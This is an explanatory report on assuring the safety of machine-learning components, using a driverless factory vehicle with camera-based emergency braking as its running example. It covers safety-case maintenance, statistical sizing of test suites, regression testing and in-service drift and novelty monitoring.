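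Developers first integrate the model into the wider system. They record their key assumptions about that system and its surroundings, such as good lighting, then set up monitoring for each assumption and a response if it stops holding. In an example from the guidance, a self-driving car tracks the light level and returns control to its human driver when daylight fades. The factory vehicle has no driver, so it waits in the hall instead.

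During integration the team also compiles an "erroneous behaviour log", a list of the wrong outputs and inputs it expects based on earlier tests. It then designs the system to remain safe when they occur. For example, a pedestrian may disappear from the model's output for a few frames while passing behind an object. The system can ignore this brief gap because people do not vanish. Similarly, if a model is right in 80 percent of frames, the system can use the majority result over several consecutive frames.

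If errors in different frames were independent, a majority vote over five frames would be right about 94 percent of the time. In fog they are not independent, because the same bank of fog can hide a person in all five frames. A useful log entry for the yard would therefore include how long the model's errors last as well as how often they happen.

The second activity tests the integrated system in operational scenarios, which are realistic sequences of events like those in a scenario catalogue. The team judges the results against the safety requirements for the whole system. If the team uses a simulator, it must show that the simulator represents the real site well enough, because simulators often model sensor noise poorly. Hawkins and colleagues prefer tests on the actual system in a controlled setting. They also suggest running the new system in "shadow" while an established one stays in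 control.

In the third activity, the developers write the argument for deployment. They have to show that the component meets its safety requirements once it is part of the system, and that it will continue to meet them in operation. They support the claim of continued safety with a design that detects and handles the errors in the log, and with the system's observed behaviour in service. The guidance gives a detailed pattern for the design, but mostly refers developers to other material for observed behaviour. Robustness decisions need the most help there, because the log contains only errors that someone predicted. As of 2021, Hawkins and colleagues had not yet validated the process through case studies.

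### Finding the evidence that a change invalidates

Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim (*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, 2026). A change to the vehicle can therefore invalidate evidence and undermine a safety case, even if the text of the case stays the same. Someone has to find the affected evidence, which is slow in a large argument.

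In *Facilitating Change Implementation for Continuous ML-Safety Assurance*, Cheng, Doan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to automate part of the search. Their example is also a driverless factory vehicle with camera-based emergency braking. Their method starts from the current model, its safety case and the documents supporting each piece of evidence. Incident reports, new regulations, changes on the factory floor and warnings from monitors can prompt an analysis.

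In this method, engineers rewrite each assumption or piece of evidence as a measurable quantity or a logical formula, so that software can check whether it still holds. They also attach "semantic tags", such as "braking distance" or "detection", and store everything in a database, where a query for a tag finds every part of the argument that mentions the subject.

One formula concerns false alarms. The safety case treats them as a nuisance and not a danger, provided that the vehicle behind keeps its distance. In slightly simplified notation:

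for all t: (gap(t) ≥ s and false alarm at t and sensors report an object at t) → gap(t′) > 0 for every t′ from t to t + T

Here gap(t) is the distance to the vehicle behind at time t, s is the longest distance that vehicle needs to stop, and T is the longest time the braking vehicle needs to stop. If the vehicle behind is far enough away when the false alarm occurs, the gap never reaches zero.

The formula can be true even when the system is unsafe, because an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose heavier loads increase s from five metres to eight while vehicles still follow at six. The condition gap(t) ≥ s is then false, so the formula remains true even though a rear-end collision has become possible. The team would have to record the safe following distance as a separate assumption and check it too.

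### Tracing a new camera

Suppose the plant can no longer buy camera C1. The replacement takes 20 frames a second instead of 10, and its images are larger. An engineer queries the database for "camera", "detection" and "frame rate", and finds four items:

| Item | Stored as | Status with the new camera |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle stops within 5 metres | Formula | Depends on processing time |
| Error in fog is at most 6 percent | Result of test T-118 | Needs a new test |
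| Training images cover conditions in the yard | Measure of data coverage | Needs images from the new camera |
| False alarms do not cause rear-end collisions | Formula | Still valid |

The stopping distance is v × (time between frames + processing time) + v²/2a, where v is the speed and a the deceleration. At 3 m/s, with a deceleration of 1 m/s² and 0.05 seconds of processing, the distance is 4.95 metres with the old camera and 4.8 metres with the new one, if processing takes no longer. Cheng and colleagues use a higher frame rate as an example of a change that can only shorten this distance, but that holds only if everything else stays the same. If the larger images take 0.15 seconds to process, the vehicle needs 5.1 metres to stop and the formula becomes false.

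The fog test shows why automatic checks are not enough. The database still lists a 5 percent error, which is below the 6 percent limit, so software would mark the evidence as valid. Someone has to know that the figure came from the old camera. Each result therefore needs a link to the system version that produced it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) similarly calls for timestamps on evidence and automated links to earlier versions.

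In Cheng and colleagues' proposal, the team updates the stored values and closes the task if all the evidence remains valid. If some of the evidence fails, the team tries to restore it, for instance by collecting more data. If the change does not fit the existing argument at all, people have to restructure the argument. They would have to do this if the developers replaced an object detector with a model that labels every pixel, because the two make different kinds of error. The new camera is an example of the second case, since the argument can stay the same but the plant needs new images, new tests and perhaps a faster processor.

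Recalculating the stopping distance takes minutes, but the fog test has to wait for foggy mornings. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes labelling each claim in advance with the effort needed to renew its evidence. After a change, engineers rank the reopened claims by effort and importance to safety, and state whether each needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that someone also has to approve the updated safety case when the work is complete, and that a gradual roll-out can leave several versions in operation at once. The plant would then need to keep the old record in force for vehicles that still carry camera C1.

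A query finds only what someone has tagged. The team chose the 60-metre visibility limit by testing the old camera, but if they tagged it only "fog" and "sensor", a search for "camera" would miss it. Cheng and colleagues recognise that an argument may have gaps and suggest also repeating some of the original tests. Other methods flag too much. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes one in which people must remove the false positives by hand.

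Cheng and colleagues built a prototype that displays the argument as a tree and highlights affected evidence in red, but they did not measure how much time it saves or how many affected items it misses. This lack of evaluation is typical of the field. In *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026) reviewed 44 studies of tools for monitoring, tracing and auditing machine learning and found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations in realistic production settings.

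### Whether a safety case only confirms what its authors believe

Careful records do not help much if the people who wrote them looked only for favourable evidence. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. Haddon-Cave called it "essentially a 'paperwork' exercise", in a passage that *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes alongside similar criticism from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Leveson's main concern is confirmation bias, because people who must show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

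Habli, Alexander and Hawkins support safety cases, and two of them worked on AMLAS. They accept confirmation bias as a credible criticism but reject the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project. Hobbs (2015) writes in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers have shown it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without such bias.

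The yard record could be misleading even if every statement in it were true. A team eager to start the dawn shift might photograph the yard on mornings when visibility was just under 244 metres. The 5 percent error would be accurate for those mornings, but it would be weak evidence of the error when fog cuts visibility to 60 metres.

An independent reviewer might ask how thick the fog was, but appointing one is not enough. The Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that they usually take part only occasionally and late in the work. Owotogbe and colleagues want audits to disclose who chose and paid the auditor and whether the auditor helped to build the system. In the yard, the reviewer would also need the visibility reading for every test frame, and ideally the right to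 choose some of the frames.

A second reply is to make the search for counter-evidence part of the safety case. Engineers call a reason to doubt a claim a defeater. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim, as the thin fog weakens the test result. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a near miss at 100 metres of visibility. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns advanced AI models, accepts that developers will argue for safety as strongly as they can, and proposes a systematic search for defeaters to counter this. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest writing a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe.

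They would judge each piece of evidence by how well it separates the claim from its opposite. One measure they describe is

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. Suppose a model that meets the fog criterion has a 90 percent chance of passing a test in artificial fog, and a model that does not meet it has a 60 percent chance. A pass then scores only 0.2. If an inadequate model would pass a test in real fog just 5 percent of the time, a pass there scores about 0.89. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements of low, medium or high instead of numbers. This caution seems right, given that the authors of *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* know of little evidence that numerical methods give trustworthy results in practice.

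Teams also need to record the doubts they have found. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for this, based on 16 criteria drawn mainly from 46 papers. For the misted lens, the card would record who raised the problem, the system version, where the problem occurs, how serious it is, what the team did about it and what risk remains. It would also list rejected objections and why they were rejected, so that a later reviewer can reopen one if conditions change. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies but have not yet tested them with users.

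An expiry date prompts a review even when nobody notices the events that should trigger one. The yard record lapses after a year even if nobody has reported a problem, which limits how long a biased judgement can stand. However, the same team could renew the record just by changing the date. A stricter rule would require a new test before renewal, using new fog images from the past winter chosen by someone who had no part in the first test.

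## Building and maintaining the test suite

The fog test in the yard record is part of a test suite, a collection of cases with known correct answers that developers run on each version of a model. Even as the plant changes, the suite has to include enough cases of every assumed shift to check whether the model meets the error limits.

### Turning assumed shifts into test data

The simplest method is to divide real test images into slices, such as all frames with visibility of 60 to 244 metres, and score the model on each slice separately. Teams need to save the conditions with the images, because testers cannot reliably sort frames by fog afterwards without the visibility readings. The National Academies committee wants teams to measure both error and calibration within each scenario. Predictions made with 99 percent confidence should be right 99 percent of the time, in fog as well as in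 clear air.

Some situations are too rare or dangerous to photograph, so developers simulate them. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes an emergency brake for cars, built for a simulated environment. A script placed each of eight simulated people in 616 scenarios. In 560 of these, the person crosses the road from the left or right, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, the person walks along the road. Because the script controlled the scene, it could also label every image.

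The SMIRK team kept the ODD narrow, with clear daylight and at most one pedestrian. Three levels of fog and three of light would have multiplied the 4,928 scenarios by nine. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) describes combinatorial testing as a way to limit this growth. Testers choose scenes so that, for example, every pair of values from different conditions appears in at least one scene. Six conditions with three values each have 729 combinations, but 12 well-chosen scenes include every pair. Interactions among six or fewer inputs trigger most failures in ordinary software, but this may not be true of neural networks.

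Corrupted inputs, such as photographs with artificial fog, keep their original labels. Metamorphic testing extends this idea to unlabelled images. Testers state how the output should respond to a known change in the input, then check whether it does. For example, adding a little mist should not change "person detected" to "no person present". A model that misses the person both with and without the mist still passes this test.

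Similar alterations can reveal whether a model relies on irrelevant cues. The National Academies suggest changing the backgrounds of images, or using explanation tools that show which regions led to a decision. In the factory, testers could recolour the orange vests. If the model then misses more people, it has been relying on the vests' colour. An ordinary test would not show this, because workers wear the same vests in the test images as in the training images. Developers can also recolour vests in the training images, so that the model does not learn to rely on the cue.

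Developers test a novelty detector on kinds of object that they held back from training. In SMIRK, simple shapes represent objects that should not trigger the brake. Cylinders appeared in the development data, spheres and cones in the internal tests, and cubes and pyramids only in the final verification. The National Academies also suggest training the detector on increasing numbers of known novelties and extrapolating its error on the held-out ones. However, a detector that rejects cubes may still fail to flag other novelties, such as a worker in an exoskeleton.

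### Why a separate team should specify the verification data

The University of York's *Verification of the learned model* requires test data to be disjoint from the training data. Splitting one collection at random satisfies that requirement, but both sets have the same gaps. For example, if the developers photographed no kneeling workers, the model never learns to detect them and the test doesn't reveal the failure.

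The National Academies want the verification team to write its own data requirements for each learned component and to collect its own data. A team that works from the hazards, without looking at the training set, might ask for data on kneeling workers even if the training set has none. Separating the teams also keeps the developers, who know which cases the model handles well, from choosing the test cases.

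Test data can share the training data's gaps when both come from the same source, as happened with SMIRK. Its developers split the data by person, so the final verification used three figures the model had never seen, including a child and a construction worker. A random split would have put nearly identical frames of the same figure in both training and test data. But all the figures came from one simulator's catalogue, in which every child is a boy and every road worker is a man. A separate team using the same catalogue would have had the same gap. In the yard, getting independent test data would mean paying for a second round of photography, ideally in different weeks and with different workers.

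### How many cases a slice needs

Suppose the acceptance criterion allows one failure in 1,000 cases, and the model passes all n independent cases in a test. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a test without failures would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

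For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. To show that the failure rate is at most 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

The calculation applies to each slice separately. Three levels of fog, three of light and four postures make 36 slices, which need 36 × 3,000 = 108,000 cases. If the team instead spread 3,000 cases over all the slices, each would get about 83, and a perfect score on a slice would show only that its failure rate is below 3.6 percent.

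A perfect score in every slice is also unlikely. A model that fails once in 10,000 cases is ten times better than the criterion requires, but would still fail about 11 of the 108,000 cases. To have a 90 percent chance of no failures at all, its true failure rate would have to be about one in a million. The team should decide before the test how many failures it will accept and enlarge the sample to match. Allowing one failure in a slice raises the number of cases that slice needs from 3,000 to about 4,700. The 95 percent confidence applies to each slice separately. For 95 percent confidence in all 36 bounds at once, each slice would need about 6,600 cases without a failure, or 237,000 in total.

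These figures assume independent cases, and successive video frames are far from independent. If the model misses a kneeling worker in one frame, it will probably miss the same worker a tenth of a second later. A rough correction divides the number of frames by

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of frames per encounter and r is the correlation between failures in the same encounter. Camera C1 takes 10 frames a second, so a ten-second encounter produces 100 frames. If r is 0.5, they count for about two independent cases. The camera could record 108,000 frames in three hours, but the equivalent of 108,000 independent cases would take about 150 hours of encounters.

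Test T-118 in the yard record could have the same problem. It found 200 errors in 4,000 fog frames. If those frames came from 40 encounters with the same correlation, they would provide only about as much information as 80 independent cases. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate would then be around 11 percent, above the record's limit of 6 percent. The record should state the number of encounters and foggy mornings as well as the number of frames.

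### Comparing a new model with the old one

Regression testing means rerunning the suite after a change to find cases that used to pass and now fail. Suppose the old model makes 500 errors on 10,000 cases and the new one makes 400. Pairing the results case by case gives this table:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 9,350 | 150 |
| **Old model wrong** | 250 | 250 |

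The average error falls from 5 to 4 percent because the new model repairs 250 cases and breaks 150. It would fall by the same amount if the model repaired 100 cases and broke none, because the average reflects only the difference between repairs and breakages.

The new model is almost certainly better on average. If the two models were equally good, each of the 400 cases on which they disagree would be like a coin toss, and the chance of the new model being right in at least 250 would be less than one in a million. It could still be more dangerous, because the 250 repaired cases might be needless stops and the 150 broken ones might be people the vehicle no longer detects. The new errors may also be concentrated in one slice of the test suite. If 90 of them fall in a slice of 400 cases showing workers partly hidden by pallets, the error rate in that slice could rise from 5 percent to at least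 22 percent.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use "negative flip" to mean a case that the old version of a model got right and the new version gets wrong. They studied five updates to small open-weight language models that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. On one set of programming tasks, the old versions solved 121 to 296 tasks, depending on the update, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of those.

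After a model update, a team should rerun the whole suite, even though rechecking only the cases on which the old model was unsure would be faster. In Sheng and Lu's tests, low confidence was a fairly good guide to which multiple-choice answers broke, but a much weaker one for programming. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), which concerns classifiers, adds that an update can also break cases the old model got right with high confidence.

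People then have to review the broken cases. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) treats a newly failing test as a reason to inspect the case, not as proof of a fault. The label may be wrong, or the change may be due to chance, since *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that the random starting point of training can affect a model's results. Developers can estimate how much is due to chance by training the old design twice and counting the cases on which the two copies disagree. Reviewing all 150 cases at five minutes each would take more than 12 hours. A team can reduce this work by setting a rule in advance. For example, the rule could forbid updates that break any case in which a person stands within braking distance, but allow a limited number of new false alarms.

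Another option is to keep the old model in use for some inputs. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10 percent of requests with the highest estimated risk back to the old version. In two of the three examples they discuss, this brought no clear net gain because the old version got some requests wrong that the new one would have answered correctly. The factory vehicle could run both models and brake if either detects a person. It would then brake for people that only the old model detects, but it would also brake for both models' false alarms and need more computing power.

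### How a test suite ages

The images in a test suite show the plant as it was when the team collected them. After a few years the hall may have new shelving, different vests and a different camera, so a high score on the old images becomes less reliable as a measure of the current error.

Labels can become outdated even if the scene looks the same. The change to heavier pallets, for example, would lengthen the stopping distance, and the regression report would then list correct answers from a model trained for the longer distance as failures. If the team has stored the person's distance along with each label, software can recalculate the labels. Otherwise, someone has to look at the frames again.

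Reusing a test suite also fits the model to it, even if developers never train on the test cases. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes. Picking the best of several candidates favours those that were lucky on these particular cases. Running many tests makes a false success more likely. Developers also use earlier scores to design later candidates, so those candidates depend on the test set.

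Sun and colleagues measured the effect of reusing test cases in an automated search. In each of 200 rounds, a language model proposed up to eight changes to a classifier, and the search kept the best-scoring candidate if it beat the current version on the same 2,000 cases. They ran the search 30 times and checked the results on 50,000 cases that the search never used. Of about 390 accepted changes, 75 brought no real improvement. The final classifiers still improved by 7.04 percentage points on average, and the reused cases overstated this gain by only 0.43 points.

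Experience with public benchmarks is also fairly reassuring. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) reports that heavily reused benchmarks often remain useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, another standard image collection, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* attributes most of these drops to distribution shift and little to overfitting to the old tests. The drops occurred even though the researchers had tried to reproduce the original collection process, so for a safety team, changes in the data after deployment may matter more than test reuse.

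A braking model tested on slices may also be less protected against overfitting than those benchmarks. Research cited in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* suggests that having many possible answers limits overfitting, but the braking model has only two. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows that protection can weaken when a benchmark reports many criteria, because a candidate then has many ways to look like the best so far. Over part of the range studied, the number of cases needed grows exponentially with the number of criteria. A team that publishes 36 slice scores after every test learns more about the model's weaknesses, but the test set may become unreliable sooner. A manufacturer that validates each update of a medical device on the same patients faces a similar risk.

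### Keeping the suite valid, and what it costs

A sealed set is a set of cases that developers cannot see. In Sun and colleagues' method, the evaluators report only whether they accept a candidate, and they demand stronger evidence as the search goes on. In the experiment with 2,000 cases, this method accepted no false improvements. It accepted 3.2 changes per run instead of 13, but the final classifiers improved by almost the same amount, 7.02 points.

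The cost is that small improvements become harder to prove. The smallest gain that the method can reliably detect is approximately

√(2dL / n)

where n is the number of cases, d is the share on which the two models disagree, and L grows with the number of rounds and accepted changes. In the regression example, n is 10,000 and d is 4 percent. With one candidate per round and a 5 percent risk of any false acceptance, the smallest detectable gain is 0.64 percentage points in the first round. By the 20th round, after five accepted changes, it is 1.35 points. The new model's gain of one point would pass in the first round and fail in the 20th. Keeping the original sensitivity would take about 45,000 cases.

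Sealing a test set also hides failures that developers need to fix. If the vehicle fails to detect kneeling workers, the developers have to know, but telling them makes the set less independent. A team can keep an open suite for diagnosis and a sealed one for release decisions, but it then has to collect both.

Versioning means giving each state of the suite a number and storing that number with every result. If the cases have changed since version 2, a score on version 3 is weak evidence of progress, so developers have to rerun the old model on the new suite. This requires storage, computing time and old software that still runs.

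Near misses and other field failures should become new test cases, since they show conditions the developers failed to foresee. Each one needs careful labelling, and the team has to keep frames from the same incident out of the training data. A suite full of past failures overrepresents difficult situations, so its average error is not an estimate of the error in service, and the team needs a separate random sample for that.

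Retiring outdated test cases keeps them from distorting the results, but it also lets a team raise its score by deleting failures. For each retired case, the team should record the reason, who approved the removal, and the model's score with and without the case, even though this takes reviewers' time. The team should also archive retired cases, because they may become relevant again. For example, images of night work are irrelevant while the ODD excludes it, but the plant may later add a night shift.

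### When nobody maintains the test software

The tools that run the tests can also stop being maintained. *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools* (Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues, August 2026) examines 28 tools hosted on GitHub. It classifies a tool as active if its main code had changed in the previous 180 days. On 21 January 2026, five tools were active, 22 were inactive, and the owners of one had archived it. The study gives the median time from a tool's first recorded change to inactivity as 40.6 months in one passage and 34.7 months in another, so "about three years" is a safer summary.

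Popularity was a poor guide to whether a tool was still maintained. CleverHans, a library for testing models against attacks, was inactive despite having over 6,400 stars (bookmarks) on GitHub. An inactive tool can still be usable if it is mature and needs few changes, but it may stop working with newer machine-learning software, or its attacks may become outdated and give false reassurance. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of each tool and preserving the software environment in which it ran. A plant that expects to use its vehicles for ten years may have to maintain some of the tools itself.

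Most of the 28 tools focus on deliberate attacks, so a team that wants to test robustness to fog or dimmer lamps will find less ready-made software.

### Testing against shifts as they appear

Developers have to guess in advance which shifts belong in a test suite. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a way to add tests after deployment. When new data differ from the old, engineers reproduce the difference in older, labelled data and measure how the model performs. They do not have to wait for new labels, which in many applications arrive late or never.

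Engineers first need to know whether the world has changed or only the way the system records it. In one example from the study, a model predicts which customers will leave a music service. Recorded listening may fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to leave. It may also fall because a fault in the data system has replaced some of the counts with zeros, which don't reflect how much those customers listened. A standard method estimates the model's F1 score, an accuracy measure between 0 and 1, by reweighting old data to resemble the new. The estimate was within 0.01 of the true score when customers' behaviour had changed. When the fault was the cause, it was off by 0.16, whereas assuming that nothing had changed would have given an error of 0.09.

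Leest and colleagues reproduce both kinds of change. Suppose the yard starts its dawn shift, which raises fog from 5 to 30 percent of operating time, and the camera's maker changes how the firmware processes images. Engineers would run stored raw images through the new firmware, then weight each fog frame by 0.30/0.05 = 6 and each clear frame by 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74. The weights come from the visibility sensor, which the firmware does not affect.

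If the new firmware raises model B's error from 2 to 3 percent in clear air and from 5 to 8 percent in fog, the model's estimated error under the current weather mix is 4.5 percent. With the old firmware it would be 2.9 percent, so restoring that firmware would reduce the error by 1.6 percentage points. Under the old weather mix, the same repair would appear to reduce the error by only 1.1 points, which is why the method tests repairs under current conditions.

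In experiments on real datasets with artificial faults, reproducing both changes generally gave the best estimates. When the fault caused missing values in the music service's data, the average error in the estimated F1 score was 0.068, compared with 0.099 for reweighting alone. The tests also showed that a large fault may do little harm. In one week, customer profiles were missing for a substantial share of cases, but restoring them would barely have helped. Correcting a smaller problem with payment data would have helped most.

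The method missed a sharp drop in performance in another week, when the share of customers leaving nearly doubled. Reweighting assumes that the relation between the measured conditions and the right answers is unchanged, so it cannot reproduce a concept shift such as a longer stopping distance. Most of the experiments also assumed that engineers had already identified the faults, and all of them used tabular data instead of images. For a camera, the plant's engineers would need to keep raw images and have labelled examples of every condition they want to reproduce.

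## Monitoring in service and keeping the monitors valid

In service, the vehicle's camera produces ten unlabelled frames a second, so a test suite cannot reveal errors on them. Monitors use other signals instead, such as a visibility reading, a change in the images, or a small sample that someone labels later.

### What a monitor's specification contains

The yard record names a visibility sensor and two limits, but an engineer could not build the monitor from that entry. It leaves open how often the sensor reports, how fast the vehicle must react and who may reopen the yard after thick fog. Here are fuller specifications for two of the yard's monitors, with invented figures:

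| | Visibility check | Fog-share check |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption watched | Visibility in the yard is at least 60 metres | Fog takes up at most 40 percent of operating time in any month |
| Signal | Sensor at the yard door | Hours of operation in fog, divided by the hours planned for the month |
| Update rate | Once a second | Once a day |
| Threshold | Step 1: below 244 metres. Step 2: below 60 metres, or no reading for two seconds | 35 percent |
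| Response | Step 1: slow to 1.5 m/s. Step 2: vehicles in the hall wait, and those in the yard crawl to the nearest door at 0.5 m/s | Reopen the robustness decision |
| Deadline | Two seconds | Three days |
| Responsible person | Shift supervisor, who reopens the yard | Head of vehicle safety |

The deadlines depend on how quickly harm could follow. At 3 m/s, the vehicle covers six metres in two seconds. If the plant plans 300 hours of operation in a month, the fog share reaches its trigger after 105 hours of fog and its limit after 120. With five hours of fog a day, the owner has three days to act. Dividing fog hours by planned hours prevents one foggy morning at the start of a month from setting off the trigger.

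Stopping at once is not always safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or in contact with something. In the yard, a vehicle that stopped in thick fog could become an obstacle for lorries, so the specification requires it to crawl to a door instead.

Many teams never write their monitoring rules down this fully. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers who set rules by their own judgement, such as an alert when the share of premium accounts changes by more than ten percent. They often record the rule only in chat messages or personal notes, so the response depends heavily on who receives the alert. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and found that software does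 much of the detecting, while people still do much of the configuring, investigating and responding.

### Checks on the stated conditions

An ODD check compares a measured condition with a written limit, as the visibility check does. It needs a sensor that keeps working in the conditions it measures and does not share the camera's faults. Staff can easily understand the check and can often confirm a reading by looking outside.

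The ODD check covers only listed conditions, measured where the sensor stands, so it may miss thicker fog at the far end of the yard. Separate limits for each condition can also miss untested combinations, such as visibility of 70 metres in dim evening light. The worker in an exoskeleton would not trigger any ODD check either.

### Novelty detectors and false alarms

A novelty detector could flag the exoskeleton, but only if its score reflects novelty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that common methods measure something else. Some treat the model's uncertainty as a sign of novelty. A blurred frame of an ordinary worker could then raise an alarm, while an unfamiliar machine that the model confidently mistakes for a pallet would not. Others measure how far a new image's features (the intermediate numbers a network computes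 from it) lie from those of the training images. An image can be far away by this measure without being novel. The researchers found that using larger models, adding data or combining the two approaches does not remove the mismatch.

A system can also stay safe in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass in simulation. Under many of the new settings, the pole stayed within its limits even though the movements were very different from those in training. A detector that halted the system at every novel input would have interrupted it needlessly in these cases.

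Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when novel inputs are rare. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is novel, and the detector flags 95 percent of novel frames and 1 percent of the rest. Among 100,000 frames, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary frames, so only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9 percent, are real. To make half of the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the share of ordinary frames flagged from 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

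At ten frames a second, the detector raises about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Whether the plant can tolerate that depends on how the vehicle responds. If each alarm makes the vehicle drive at half speed for two seconds, it covers 10 percent less ground. If each makes it stop and call a supervisor, people will soon stop using it.

The same arithmetic applies in hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* examines 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3 percent of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At the chosen threshold, the model gave an alert in 62 percent of the stays with sepsis and no alert in 87.6 percent of the others. Only 14.5 percent of its alerts were correct, or about six false alerts for every correct one.

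### Statistics on the inputs

Input-drift statistics test whether a batch of recent inputs could come from the same distribution as a reference batch. They need no labels and can detect a change that no single frame would show, such as slightly dimmer lamps. But they would miss a concept shift that leaves the images unchanged, such as the heavier pallets.

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested such statistics on 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Canada, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. They tracked the performance of a classifier for 14 conditions and tried three drift tests: one on a compressed version of the images, one on the classifier's outputs, and one on both together.

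The classifier's AUROC barely changed during the first wave of COVID-19. AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient with a condition higher than one without it. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. Kore and colleagues conclude that average performance is a poor indicator of drift. The stable AUROC could also mean that the drift did little harm to the classifier's performance on its existing tasks. But an average over a fixed list of conditions gives little information about a disease not on the list.

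Sensitivity varied widely in tests with simulated changes. The combined test detected a 5 percent increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but detected an increase in patients over 65 only when it reached 30 percent. The researchers could not explain the difference. Sensitivity also depended on the number of images. The test detected a 40 percent increase in male patients with 4,000 images, but none of the increases tried with 500. A large provider may take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one needs months. A team that ran such a test every day at the usual 5 percent significance level, without correcting for repeated testing, would expect about 18 false alarms a year.

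Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, show how a drift alarm can be correct and still irrelevant. In many networks, the last layer computes its outputs as

z = Wh + b

where h is the list of features, and W and b are fixed numbers from training. Any change δ in the features for which Wδ = 0 leaves the outputs exactly as they were. The classifiers in the study had 1,024 features. For the five diagnoses that the researchers studied, 1,019 of the 1,024 independent directions in which the features can move have no effect on the answer.

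In six tests, Badea and colleagues moved the features only in directions that left every output unchanged. A monitor on the features raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor on the outputs never did. They then altered the X-rays themselves in 30 ways, such as by blurring or darkening them. The feature monitor raised an alarm in 97 percent of cases and the output monitor in 52 percent.

Signals from the outputs best predicted the fall in the accuracy of the probabilities, but a signal from the features best predicted the loss of AUROC, so a team has to decide which kind of harm matters before it chooses a signal. Both main classifiers fell short of the quality the study had required in advance, but two better models gave the same result in the six tests.

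A statistic also needs an exact threshold and a response. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated convoy of cars that read speed-limit signs. The monitor compares the colour values of each sign image with those of the training images, separately for red, green and blue. If the match is poor (a p-value of 0.01 or less), the car stops relying on the sign and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. The published formula flags an image when any one colour crosses the threshold, but one sentence in the text requires all three to cross it, so two engineers could build quite different monitors from the same description. Flagging on any one colour could wrongly flag up to 3 percent of ordinary images, while requiring all three would wrongly flag at most 1 percent.

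### Performance on labelled samples

Labels are the most direct way to tell whether a model has gotten worse. They can reveal a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, but they cost money and arrive late, and a small sample may contain few errors.

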